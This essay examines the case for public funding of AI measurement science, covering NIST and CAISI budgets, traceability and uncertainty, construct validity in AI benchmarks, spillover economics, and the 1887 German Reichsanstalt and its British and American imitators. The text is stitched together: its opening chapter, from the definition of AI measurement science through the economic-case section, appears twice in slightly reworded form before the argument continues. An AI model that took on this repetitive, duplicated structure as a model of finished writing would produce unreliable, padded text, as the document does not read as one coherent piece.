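# Public investment in AI measurement science as an instrument of national policy

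## What AI measurement science is and why governments are asked to pay for it

AI measurement science is the study of methods for assessing the properties and effects of AI systems. It covers evaluation, which tests a system from the outside by giving it tasks and scoring what it does, and interpretability, which explains a system's behavior by examining its internal computations. AI companies, universities and nonprofit groups do much of this work, and governments pay for part of it. In the United States, the leading public body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is better known for maintaining the country's standards of mass, length and time.

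People who want more public money for this research often appeal to national rivalry. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and some two dozen co-signers, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. They called full funding of NIST's work on AI testing, evaluation and interpretability critical to "maintaining the United States' edge" in AI. In webinar slides from the same month, NIST (2026) said its AI program aimed, among other things, to "expand U.S. AI dominance" by supplying measurement science, testing and standards. Some advocates compare such spending with the founding of national physics and standards institutes from the 1880s on. They regard both as competitive infrastructure, meaning shared public facilities justified by the advantage they give a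 nation's firms or government over foreign rivals. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what those institutes achieved and partly on what AI tests measure.

The sums for AI measurement are small. Congress gave NIST about $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, with instructions, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, to set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million for the government's AI testing center within NIST. The government founded that center as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, the administration asked to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027 while cutting NIST as a whole by more than a quarter, excluding projects added by members of Congress.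 Britain spends more on its equivalent. The UK science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million for the AI Security Institute in 2026/27, compared with £131 million for the National Measurement System, which pays for traditional metrology.

Five technology companies expected capital spending for 2026 that adds up to as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Not all of that is for AI, but at that rate the five companies would spend CAISI's $10 million in a little over six minutes. Nobody has worked out how much the center should cost. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill authorizing $20 million a year, proposed $100 million instead and then withdrew the proposal, conceding that the right amount could not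 yet be known. Cost is a weak objection to budgets this small, and it is harder to determine what the money buys.

### A shop scale and a mathematics benchmark

Metrology is the science of measurement, including units, instruments, calibration and statements of uncertainty. A measurement standard is a physical or computational reference against which people compare other measurements. Each country has one national metrology institute, which maintains the country's measurement standards and calibrates instruments against them. Examples are NIST in the United States, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain and the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) in Germany.

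For example, a state or local inspector checks a shop scale with field weights. Those weights change slightly with wear and moisture, so a state laboratory periodically compares them with its own working standards. The laboratory calibrates those standards against reference weights from NIST, and NIST compares the reference weights with the kilogram itself. Metrologists call this traceability. In its vocabulary, the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *metrological traceability* as requiring an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations back to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty.

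Measurement uncertainty is a range within which the true value should lie, with a given confidence. JCGM's *measurement standard* gives the example of a one-kilogram weight with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms, or three parts in a billion. A range of twice that figure on either side should contain the true mass about 95% of the time. When the errors at each link in a calibration chain are independent, the uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the reference weight contributes 1 milligram, the state laboratory 5 and the inspector's field weight 50. The total is √(1² + 5² + 50²), or just over 50 milligrams. Nearly all of it comes from the last and cheapest step, so a grocer can rely on the national kilogram without owning anything like NIST's equipment.

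JCGM warns that a traceable result may still be mistaken or too uncertain for its purpose. Under its policy, NIST takes responsibility only for its part of the chain, and other organizations must establish the traceability of their own results. So in the traditional arrangement, the public pays for the top of the chain, and whoever needs the measurement pays much of the cost lower down.

The word "standard" has another meaning in this field. A documentary standard is a written specification or procedure that parties agree to follow, such as the dimensions of a shipping container. Such standards are voluntary, so a government can get its text approved without anyone using it. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that also signed the April letter, an international committee in the 1960s published a Soviet container specification alongside the one that American firms backed.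 Nobody wanted the Soviet containers, and the committee later dropped the specification.

If an AI system answers 90 out of 100 mathematics problems correctly, the usual statistical formula gives that score a standard uncertainty of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 84 to 96. This range accounts for luck in which problems the tester drew, but not for the wording of the prompts, grading mistakes, or the possibility that the system saw some of the problems during training. The score also can't be traced to a higher standard, because no laboratory keeps a reference quantity of mathematical reasoning, and there is no known way to convert a score of 90 on this test into a score on another. JCGM's definition allows an agreed procedure to serve as the reference instead of an object, but only for a quantity with a unit, where differences and ratios mean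 something. The score is a sound count of correct answers, but it can at best rank systems by reasoning, since scoring 80 rather than 40 does not show that a system reasons twice as well.

Concluding that an AI model reasons mathematically because it can answer a set of problems raises the question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. The question hardly arises for shop scales, because physicists agree on what mass is.

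### What NIST's own researchers count as unsolved

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, acknowledges that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone establish that the measurement is valid. The post, by CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, was in circulation by January 2026. It uses the mathematics case above as an example of a capability claim that goes further than the test supports.

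Keller and colleagues list many open questions, including whether a score on one task predicts performance on another or behavior in public use, how much the result changes with the prompt, and how an evaluator can tell how much of the test was in the training data. They observe that some published results lack error bars, that many reports rank models without accounting for uncertainty, and that many evaluations lack a human baseline, such as the accuracy of expert physicians beside that of a diagnostic tool. They also want methods for measuring effects in the field, including whether AI helps people carry out physical tasks in a biology laboratory. On interpretability, they ask when a model's written reasoning or its hidden activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) could support a more reliable measurement than its outputs alone.

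Metrologists have long experience with some of this work, especially error bars, comparisons between instruments and the reporting of results, but they have much less to offer on construct validity. NPL, which wants a leading part in AI testing, concedes in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that most metrology institutes lack expertise in how AI affects people and organizations, and that their thoroughness makes them slow in a fast-moving field.

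CAISI's researchers describe their field as full of unsolved problems, and they have an obvious interest in doing so. But their description makes it harder to present AI measurement as finished infrastructure that needs only upkeep, like the weights used to check shop scales. Much of the money would go to finding out whether suitable references can exist at all. IFP, which favors a larger NIST, calls the present state of the science "pre-paradigmatic".

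### The economic case, and a doubt about it

Economists who favor public funding start from the fact that a measurement method is non-rival, meaning that one laboratory's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. Suppose a reliable way of detecting test questions in training data would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $2 million to each of twenty companies. The method is worth $40 million in all, but no company would develop it alone, and once it is published the other nineteen can use it for free.

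These benefits to parties other than the developer are called spillovers. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that firms invest less in research than would be best for society, and names interpretability among the fields with little short-term return for any single company. A large economic literature supports the general argument. But CSIS doesn't estimate the shortfall in interpretability research, and several leading AI companies do employ interpretability teams, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

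Gregory Tassey, an economist who worked for many years at NIST, uses the term "infratechnology" for technical tools, such as test methods and reference data, that a whole industry uses but single firms underfund. One example is NISTmAb, an antibody that NIST characterized in great detail and released in 2016. Drugs made with living cells vary a little from batch to batch, so manufacturers run the NIST molecule through their instruments to check that the instruments work. IFP reports wide use of it in the United States and abroad. Any one drug company could have made such a molecule for itself, but it would have had trouble persuading its competitors to calibrate against it.

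Another argument for public funding is that it can help buyers and sellers coordinate. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems learns little from the vendors' scores if each vendor ran its own test, and the vendor with the better product cannot prove it. Both sides would gain from a common test, but neither can impose one. Stevie Bergman of CAISI said at a 2026 conference that organizations adopting AI need to be able to judge which system suits their use (quoted in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*). The same reasoning applies between countries. Semerjian and Watters (1998) argued in *Metrology* that once governments lower tariffs, measurements that everyone accepts help remove the remaining technical barriers to trade.

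A skeptic could accept all this and still object that private parties might pay for AI tests anyway, in which case public money would just replace theirs. A seller with a good product has reason to pay to have it certified. A large customer can make testing a condition of purchase. An insurer has the strongest reason to find out how likely damage is, because it would have to cover it. In the 1890s, American fire insurers put up money for the electrical-testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

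I think the best answer distinguishes testing a product from developing the test method. Private parties readily pay to have a particular product tested. They are less likely to pay for research into what the result means, or for a reference that their rivals will also use. NPL divides the work in roughly the same way. It would develop techniques, reference data sets and standards for evaluating AI, and leave the continuing certification of AI products to specialized bodies or regulators.

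## What AI measurement science is and why governments are asked to pay for it

AI measurement science is the study of methods for assessing the properties and effects of AI systems. It covers evaluation, which tests a system by giving it tasks and scoring what it does, and interpretability, which explains a system's behavior by examining its internal computations. AI companies, universities and nonprofit groups do much of this work, and governments pay for part of it. In the United States, the leading public body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), better known for maintaining the country's standards for mass, length and time.

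Advocates of more public funding for this research often appeal to national rivalry. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee with about two dozen co-signers, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday. They called full funding of NIST's work on AI testing, evaluation and interpretability critical to "maintaining the United States' edge" in AI. In webinar slides from the same month, NIST (2026) wrote that one aim of its AI program was to "expand U.S. AI dominance" by supplying measurement science, testing and standards. Some advocates compare such spending with the founding of national physics and standards institutes from the 1880s on. They regard both as competitive infrastructure, meaning shared public facilities justified by the advantage they give a nation's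 firms or government over foreign rivals. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what the older institutes achieved and partly on what AI tests measure.

The sums are small. For fiscal year 2026 Congress gave NIST about $1.85 billion. The accompanying instructions, as Federal Budget IQ quotes them, set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million for NIST's AI testing center. That center was founded as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. For 2027 the administration asked to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's total budget by more than a quarter, not counting projects that members of Congress had added, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Britain spends more on its equivalent.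 The UK science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million for the AI Security Institute in 2026/27, alongside £131 million for the National Measurement System, which pays for traditional metrology.

Five technology companies expected combined capital spending of as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). That figure includes things other than AI, but at that rate the companies would spend CAISI's $10 million in a little over six minutes. Nobody has worked out what the center should cost. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill authorizing $20 million a year, proposed $100 million instead, and then withdrew the proposal, conceding that the right amount could not yet be known, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Cost is a weak objection when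 budgets are this small, and it is harder to answer what the money buys.

### A shop scale and a mathematics benchmark

Metrology is the science of measurement, including units, instruments, calibration and statements of uncertainty. A measurement standard is a physical or computational reference against which people compare other measurements. Each country has one national metrology institute, which maintains its standards and calibrates against them. Examples are NIST in the United States, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain and the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) in Germany.

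A shop scale shows how the system works. A state or local inspector checks the scale with a set of field weights. Those weights change slightly with wear and moisture, so from time to time a laboratory compares them with its own working standards. The laboratory calibrates those standards against reference weights from NIST, and NIST compares the reference weights with the kilogram itself. Metrologists call this property traceability. *Metrological traceability*, an entry in the vocabulary published by the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), requires an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations back to a reference, with each link adding uncertainty.

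Measurement uncertainty is a stated range within which the true value should lie, with a given confidence. JCGM's *measurement standard* gives the example of a one-kilogram weight with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms, or three parts in a billion. A range of twice that figure on either side should contain the true mass about 95% of the time. When the errors at each link are independent, the uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the reference weight contributes 1 milligram, the state laboratory 5 and the inspector's field weight 50, the total is √(1² + 5² + 50²), or just over 50 milligrams. Nearly all of it comes from the last and cheapest step, which is why a grocer can rely on the national kilogram without owning anything like NIST's equipment.

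JCGM warns that a traceable result may still be mistaken or too uncertain for its purpose. Under its own policy, NIST is responsible only for the traceability of its own results, and other organizations must establish the traceability of theirs. So in the traditional arrangement, the national institute pays for the top of the chain, and whoever needs the measurement pays much of the cost lower down.

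In this field, "standard" can also mean a documentary standard, which is a written specification or procedure that parties agree to follow, such as the dimensions of a shipping container. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that also signed the April letter, an international committee in the 1960s published a Soviet container specification alongside the one that American firms backed. Nobody wanted the Soviet containers, and the committee later dropped the specification. Documentary standards like these are voluntary, so a government can get its text approved without getting anyone to use it.

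If an AI system answers 90 out of 100 mathematics problems correctly, ordinary statistics puts the standard uncertainty of that score at √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 84 to 96. This range accounts for chance in which problems the tester drew, but not for the wording of the prompts, grading mistakes, or the possibility that the system was trained on some of the problems. The score also can't be traced up a chain to a reference standard, because no laboratory keeps a reference quantity of mathematical reasoning, and it has no known conversion into a score on another test. Under JCGM's definition, an agreed procedure can serve as the reference in place of an object, but only for a quantity with a unit, where differences and ratios mean something. The score is a sound count of correct answers, but as a measure of reasoning it can at best rank systems,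 since nobody would say that a system scoring 80 reasons twice as well as one scoring 40.

Concluding that an AI system reasons mathematically because it answers a particular set of problems raises the issue of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. The issue hardly arises with shop scales, because physicists agree on what mass is.

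### What NIST's own researchers count as unsolved

In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog available by January 2026, staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman acknowledged that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone establish that the measurement is valid. The mathematics case above follows their example of a capability claim that goes further than the test supports.

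Keller and colleagues list many open questions, including whether a score on one task predicts performance on another or what a system will do once the public is using it, how much the result changes with the prompt, and how an evaluator can tell how much of the test was in the training data. They observe that some published results lack error bars, that many reports compare models while ignoring uncertainty, and that many evaluations lack a human baseline, such as the accuracy of expert physicians beside that of a diagnostic tool. They also want methods for measuring effects in the field, including whether AI helps people carry out physical tasks in a biology laboratory. They consider interpretability as a possible way to measure models, and ask when a model's reasoning or its hidden activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) could support a more reliable measurement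 than its outputs alone.

Metrologists have long experience with some of this, especially error bars, comparisons between instruments and the reporting of results. They have much less to offer on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which wants a leading part in AI testing, acknowledges that most metrology institutes probably lack staff who understand how AI affects people and organizations, and that their thoroughness makes them slow in a fast-moving field.

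CAISI's researchers have an obvious interest in describing their field as full of unsolved problems. But their description conflicts with the view that AI measurement is finished infrastructure that needs only upkeep, like the reference weights used to check shop scales. Much of the money would go to finding out whether suitable references for AI can exist at all. IFP, which favors a stronger NIST, calls the current state of the science "pre-paradigmatic".

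### The economic case, and a doubt about it

The economic case for public funding starts with the non-rival nature of measurement methods, meaning that one laboratory's use of a method doesn't limit another's. Suppose a reliable way of detecting test questions in training data would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $2 million to each of twenty companies. The method would be worth $40 million in total, but no company would develop it alone, and once one of them published it, the other nineteen could use it for free.

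Benefits that go to others instead of the developer in this way are called spillovers. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that firms invest less in research than would be best for society, and names interpretability among the fields with little short-term return for any single company. A large economic literature supports the general argument. But CSIS gives no estimate of the shortfall in interpretability research, and several leading AI companies employ interpretability teams, so its size is unknown.

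Gregory Tassey, an economist who worked for many years at NIST, uses the term "infratechnology" for technical tools, such as test methods and reference data, that a whole industry uses and single firms underfund. One example is NISTmAb, a reference molecule that NIST characterized in great detail and released in 2016. Drugs made with living cells vary a little from batch to batch, and manufacturers use the NIST molecule to check that their measuring and production tools work. IFP reports wide use of it in the United States and abroad. A large drug company could perhaps have made such a molecule for itself, but it would have had trouble persuading its competitors to calibrate against it.

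Buyers and sellers also have a coordination problem. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems learns little from the vendors' scores if each vendor ran its own test, and the vendor with the better product cannot prove it. Both sides would gain from a common test, but neither can impose one. According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Stevie Bergman of CAISI said at a 2026 conference that organizations adopting AI need to be able to judge which system suits their use. The same reasoning applies between countries. Semerjian and Watters (1998) argued in *Metrology* that once governments lower tariffs, measurements that everyone accepts help to remove the remaining technical barriers to trade.

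A skeptic could accept all this and still object to public funding because private parties have their own reasons to pay for testing. Sellers can use a certificate to show that their product is good, large customers can require testing before they buy, and insurers need to know how likely the damage they cover is. In the 1890s, American fire insurers put money into the electrical-testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. If these parties would pay for AI tests anyway, public money would only replace theirs.

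Governments are asked to pay partly because private parties fund tests more readily than test methods. A private party will readily pay to have a particular product tested, but is less likely to pay for working out what the result means or for a reference that its rivals will also use. NPL divides the work in roughly the same way. It would develop techniques, data sets and standards for evaluating AI, and leave the continuing certification of AI algorithms to specialized bodies or regulators.

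The AI companies could still fund this work together, since about half an hour of the five companies' capital spending would cover NIST's entire $55 million. But they would have more trouble getting people to believe the results. NPL emphasizes that a metrology institute has no product of its own to favor, and this may be a better argument for public funding than any shortage of private money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. OpenAI may value a neutral tester that it cannot create, or it may want the public to pay one of its costs.

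### Three claims inside "competitive infrastructure"

Foreign rivals play no part in the reasoning about non-rival use and spillovers, and some of it works against the idea of national advantage. The more easily anyone can use a method, the better the case for public funding, and the less reason to expect the benefit to stay in the country that paid. Foreign drug makers calibrate with NISTmAb too. So an advocate of competitive infrastructure has to defend three separate claims:

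1. Public measurement yields high returns.
2. The returns go mainly to the country that pays.
3. AI evaluation and interpretability resemble the measurements for which this was true.

Evidence for high returns has to show what public spending added. *How Do You Know You're Getting What You Pay For* (2022), a NIST text republished in Quality Digest, states that about half of US gross domestic product depends on weights and measures. This figure shows how much trade uses measurement, but not what another dollar for NIST would achieve or what private laboratories would have done without public spending. Answering those questions requires benefit-cost studies of particular programs.

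High returns could also spread to other countries. Governments would then still have a reason to pay, perhaps jointly, but none should expect an advantage over the others. A country may keep more of the benefit if its firms work more closely with the national laboratory, if its experts write the documentary standards that others adopt, or if its government keeps results secret. The 2027 budget request that Gates and Szakal presented promises American "dominance over foreign competitors" and includes the analysis of advanced Chinese models. Secrecy might serve the state well in that analysis, but it would not help a hospital choose a diagnostic system.

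If AI tests do not resemble older measurements, a century of success with kilograms and volts is weak evidence that AI tests will succeed, regardless of how large the returns were or who received them. Evaluation might resemble older measurement even if interpretability does not, or the reverse.

The cases that follow, from Germany's physics institute of 1887 to the AI institutes of 2026, can be compared by who paid, who gained, who controlled publication, and whether foreigners accepted the results.

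## Germany's national physics institute of 1887 and the rivals it prompted

The Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, or Imperial Institute of Physics and Technology, began work in Charlottenburg, next to Berlin, in 1887. It was the world's first national metrology institute and the forerunner of today's PTB. By 1900 people in Britain and the United States were citing it as a cause of Germany's rise in trade, and both countries soon set up their own institutes. The idea that measurement helps a country compete largely began with the Reichsanstalt, so it matters whether the institute helped German industry as much as its admirers believed.

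### Two arguments and a gift

In 1872 the mathematician Karl-Heinrich Schellbach, advised by the physicist Hermann Helmholtz and others, asked the Prussian crown prince to back a public collection of scientific instruments and machine tools that instrument makers could use as models. The Prussian Academy of Sciences rejected the idea. The astronomer Wilhelm Foerster tried again the next year, stressing surveying and other practical uses, and gained the support of the chief of the general staff. According to PTB-Mitteilungen's *PTR/PTB* (2012), an anniversary history, the Prussian parliament rejected this proposal too.

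Helmholtz revived the plan in 1883 with Werner Siemens, whose company built telegraph lines and electrical machinery. They and their colleagues told the Prussian government that precision engineering faced problems that were difficult and expensive to work on and promised private firms no direct financial return. Tassey made a similar argument about infratechnology a century later. Prussia refused. In March 1884 Siemens took a different argument to the imperial government, which Kind (2014) quotes at length in *Der Genius Loci*. Siemens wrote that the country that first enters a new field and builds industries on it has a decided advantage in the competition between nations. He also offered half a million marks, in land or money.

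Siemens signed the deed for 19,800 square meters of land in November 1885. His condition was that the empire pay for the buildings and upkeep (PTB-Mitteilungen, *120 Jahre PTR/PTB*, 2008). On March 28, 1887, the Reichstag voted 700,432 marks for buildings, equipment and staff, over Bavaria's objection.

The appeal to national rivalry succeeded after an appeal to support unprofitable research had failed, but it came with a large gift from Siemens, which may have mattered more. Siemens also had a business interest, because electrical manufacturers like him needed agreed units and the imperial weights and measures commission wasn't equipped to provide them.

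### What the money bought

Helmholtz became the institute's first president in 1888, on a salary of 24,000 marks. Some critics complained that Siemens had tailored the institute to his friend. The president ran the scientific section, which took on long investigations that university physicists had neither the time nor the equipment for. A separate director ran the technical section, which put results to industrial use and tested instruments for anyone who sent them in. A board of 24 people from government, science and industry reviewed the program and the budget.

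The most detailed contemporary account in English is *The Imperial Physico-Technical Institution in Charlottenburg* (Carhart, 1900), by an American physicist who worked there as a guest in late 1899. Carhart put the cost of land, buildings and equipment at 4.04 million marks, or about $1 million. Under Helmholtz the institute had employed 65 people on a budget of 263,000 marks. By 1899 it employed 87 and spent about 334,000. It published some thirty papers that year. Guests and volunteers could publish their results only with the institute's permission, and volunteers could not use its laboratories to obtain patents.

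Fees brought in about 40,000 marks a year, an eighth of the institute's spending. Carhart reports that the institute charged only about a quarter of what a calibration cost, which implies that calibration used some 160,000 marks a year, or nearly half the budget. The government accepted the loss, in effect a taxpayer subsidy to exporters, because certificates from Charlottenburg helped German instrument makers win foreign orders. But the institute also served foreign universities on generous terms.

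Most of the testing was humble. *Die Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt*, a description written about 1905, lists everything that the institute had tested in its first 18 years:

| Items tested | Number |
|---|---|
| Medical thermometers | 217,000 |
| Safety plugs for steam boilers | 50,000 |
| Other thermometers | 30,000 |
| Thermocouples for high temperatures | 5,000 |
| Electric lamps | 3,500 |
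| Electrical resistances | 2,500 |
| Electricity meters | 2,000 |
| Instruments for current, voltage and power | 1,800 |

Medical thermometers make up two-thirds of the items on the full list, while electrical instruments, meters, machines, resistances and cells together make up less than 3%. Counting items understates the electrical work, since testing a dynamo takes far longer than testing a thermometer, but a typical customer in those years was still a thermometer maker.

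Carl Hering, president of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, visited the institute in 1900 and found about three times as many people in the technical section as in research. The institute's successor, PTB, now has 2,100 staff and describes about 70% of its work as research.

### From the ohm to the electricity meter

Electrical companies sold current by measurement, so supplier and customer needed instruments that gave the same readings. Physicists had already defined the units. The ohm, for example, was the resistance of a specified column of mercury. The institute had to turn such definitions into objects that a workshop could use.

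Mercury columns are awkward to handle, so the institute made standard resistances from wire and compared them with its mercury standards early each year. Copper wire was unsuitable because its resistance rises by about 4% when the room warms by 10°C, whereas that of the alloy manganin changes by roughly 0.01%. PTB-Mitteilungen credits manganin to two of the institute's staff, Karl Feussner and Stephan Lindeck, who worked with a German metal company in 1892. Carhart credits the American inventor Edward Weston and writes that the Germans adopted the alloy after studying it closely. Weston invented the standard cell that the institute came to prefer, a battery with a very steady voltage.

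A laboratory can measure current if it has a known resistance and a known voltage. Feussner's compensator of 1890 did this by sending the current through a standard resistance and balancing the voltage across it against a standard cell, until a sensitive detector showed no current flowing between the two. By Ohm's law, if a resistance of 0.1 ohm has 1 volt across it, the current is 10 amperes, and an ammeter in the same circuit should read 10. The institute derived the voltage of its cells from the amount of silver that a current deposits, but Carhart noted that the figure for silver was less certain than the cells themselves.

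In 1898 a law on electrical units gave the institute its first statutory duty, to maintain those units and test electrical instruments. Two years later its physicist Ernst Gumlich found that iron containing silicon loses less energy to eddy currents, and makers of electrical machines adopted the material. PTB-Mitteilungen counts this among the institute's most important contributions to the economy. The discovery was about a material, however, and was a by-product of the measurements.

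### From street lamps to Planck's law

In 1888 the German association of gas and water engineers asked the institute for a reliable standard of light. Berlin had to choose between gas and electricity for its streets, and without a way to measure light, nobody could say which gave more of it for the money.

To compare two lamps with a photometer, an observer changes their distances until both light a surface equally. The ratio of the lamps' intensities is then the square of the ratio of their distances. Otto Lummer and Eugen Brodhun improved the method in 1889 with a glass cube that let the eye judge equality very precisely. But a photometer gives only ratios, so it needs a reference lamp. The institute investigated the Hefner lamp, a small flame burning amyl acetate, and found that it held its value to within 1.5%. Anyone who built one to the written specification got the right intensity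 without sending it to Berlin.

The institute's physicists wanted a better source than a flame, one whose radiation depended only on its temperature. Gustav Kirchhoff had shown in 1860 that a body that absorbs all the radiation falling on it would behave this way. In 1895 Lummer and Wilhelm Wien proposed making one from a heated cavity with a small hole. Light that enters the hole bounces around inside until the walls absorb it, so only the cavity's own radiation comes out.

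Wien published a formula for that radiation in 1896. It fitted until Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim measured cavities at up to 1,600°C and found more radiation at long wavelengths than the formula allowed. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum confirmed the gap at still longer wavelengths. Rubens told the Berlin theorist Max Planck on October 7, 1900, and the same day Planck found a formula that fitted all the data:

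L = (2hc²/λ⁵) × 1 / (e^(hc/λkT) − 1)

Here L is the radiance at wavelength λ and temperature T, c is the speed of light, and h and k are constants of nature. Wien's formula is the same without the "− 1". At 1,600°C the two differ by less than 0.1% at a wavelength of 1 micrometer, but at 6 micrometers Wien's formula gives a radiance 28% too low. In December Planck derived the formula by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts, which began quantum theory.

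This work gave industry a way to measure a furnace's temperature without touching it. In 1901 Ludwig Holborn and Kurlbaum built a pyrometer in which the user views a glowing filament against the furnace and adjusts the current until the filament blends into the glow behind it. The current then gives the temperature. Carhart had already named porcelain as an industry that owed much to the institute's work on high temperatures.

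The lighting engineers waited much longer, and the Hefner flame remained an official standard until 1941. In Washington, according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)*, two American physicists tried to construct an absolute standard of light, which nobody achieved in practice until 1931. Because Planck published his formula, every country could use the institute's most famous result for free.

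### Britain and the United States follow

Britain set up NPL in 1899 and 1900, on a plan similar to the German one. The motive was "to retain her supremacy in trade and in manufacture", according to *Measures for Progress* (Cochrane 1966), the official history of the American institute, which cites a paper by NPL's first director, Richard Glazebrook. The British consul general in Frankfurt held much the same view, which Carhart summarized as saying that Germany had used science to help commerce and conservative England had not.

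Americans took longer to persuade that they needed a national laboratory. The physicist Arthur Webster called for one in 1892, but several scientific journals refused his article because their editors thought such a laboratory was no business of the federal government. The United States had only an Office of Weights and Measures, which spent about $9,400 in its last full year before Congress acted. The office could not compare thermometers below 0°C or above 50°C, and it sent its alternating-current instruments to Germany and England for checking.

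Treasury Secretary Lyman Gage proposed a laboratory to Congress in April 1900, in a letter drafted by the physicist Samuel Stratton. Gage compared annual budgets of $116,000 for the two German measurement bureaus, $62,100 for the British ones, $46,000 for Austria's, and $10,000 for the American office. According to NIST, as the laboratory is now called, leading scientists and industrialists backed the plan mainly to serve makers of electrical instruments.

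Their complaints about the lack of standards were specific. Henry Rowland of Johns Hopkins University testified that electric light companies had agreed to sell a certain lamp as 2,000 candlepower, though it gave 400 to 500 by British or German standards. Arthur Kennelly of Harvard described an industry with $200 million invested and frequent lawsuits over measurements. When engineers considered Carhart's paper that September, Samuel Sheldon told them he had worked for two companies that each had their own version of the unit. Each company's products varied by about a tenth of a percent, but the two companies' products differed from each other by 2% as a result.

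Other witnesses objected to depending on Germany. American firms sent instruments to Berlin for recalibration before selling them, because buyers did not know or accept the makers' own standards. On Carhart's first day at the German institute, its technical director consulted him about a batch of lamps that the Brooklyn Navy Yard wanted calibrated. Carhart called it humiliating that a US government office had to go abroad for this, in an industry that began in America. Hering telegraphed the House that it was a "national humiliation not to have own standards".

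These witnesses showed that depending on the German institute was slow, costly and embarrassing, but not that Germany had ever used that dependence against the United States. Carhart praised the institute's generosity to foreigners. The US Navy trusted German certificates for electricity and light because of the institute's reputation. No treaty required it to, since the Metre Convention of 1875 dealt with length and mass.

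Joseph Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, said there ought not to be any such bureau, but Congress created the National Bureau of Standards on March 3, 1901. It provided about $317,000: $250,000 for a laboratory, $25,000 for land, $10,000 for equipment, $27,140 for salaries and $5,000 for other expenses. Gage had asked for $6,000 a year for the director, about what Helmholtz had earned, but Congress cut it to $5,000. The bill's sponsor had promised that fees would largely repay the bureau's expenses, but Cochrane notes that they never did.

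The Americans openly copied the German institute. Carhart's paper, which included floor plans, was printed seven times, and NIST describes it as the blueprint for the American bureau. Stratton, the bureau's first director, toured the Reichsanstalt in 1901. The bureau still depended on the Germans the next summer, when two of his staff took electrical and high-temperature standards to Berlin to be checked.

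### Did the institute make German industry successful?

Contemporaries such as Carhart credited the institute with a large contribution to Germany's industrial renown. Cochrane, relying partly on Carhart, follows an account of the institute with a list of German successes in synthetic dyes, porcelain, optical glass and scientific instruments. Hans-Gerhard Husung, a Berlin official, told an anniversary gathering in 2007 that German measurement, which rested on the institute, had helped make "Made in Germany" a mark of quality. But Carhart was campaigning for an American copy and Husung was speaking at a celebration, and neither offered evidence of what German firms would have achieved without the institute.

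Several of these successes came too early for the institute to have caused them. German companies already led the world in synthetic dyes around 1880, and the institute's lists of tests include none related to dyes. The Jena glassworks dates from 1884. Siemens had founded his own company in 1847, and his industrial fortune helped to pay for the institute, so some of the causation ran from industry to measurement. Britain was already worried about German goods in 1887, the year the institute opened, when it passed the law requiring labels such as "Made in Germany". The institute's technical section did not have its own buildings until 1897.

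Germany had other advantages in these years. Its universities trained unusually large numbers of chemists and physicists, including those the institute hired. A national patent law of 1877 let firms profit from research. Large banks financed the electrical companies and sat on their boards, and courts enforced cartel agreements that kept prices up at home while firms expanded abroad. These advantages favored many of the same companies, so national export figures cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Cahan (1989), in *An institute for an empire*, the first scholarly history of the Reichsanstalt, describes it as bringing physics, technology, industry and the state together. That account fits the evidence better than one that treats the institute as an independent cause. A proper test would compare industries that relied heavily on its services with similar ones that did not, before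 and after 1887.

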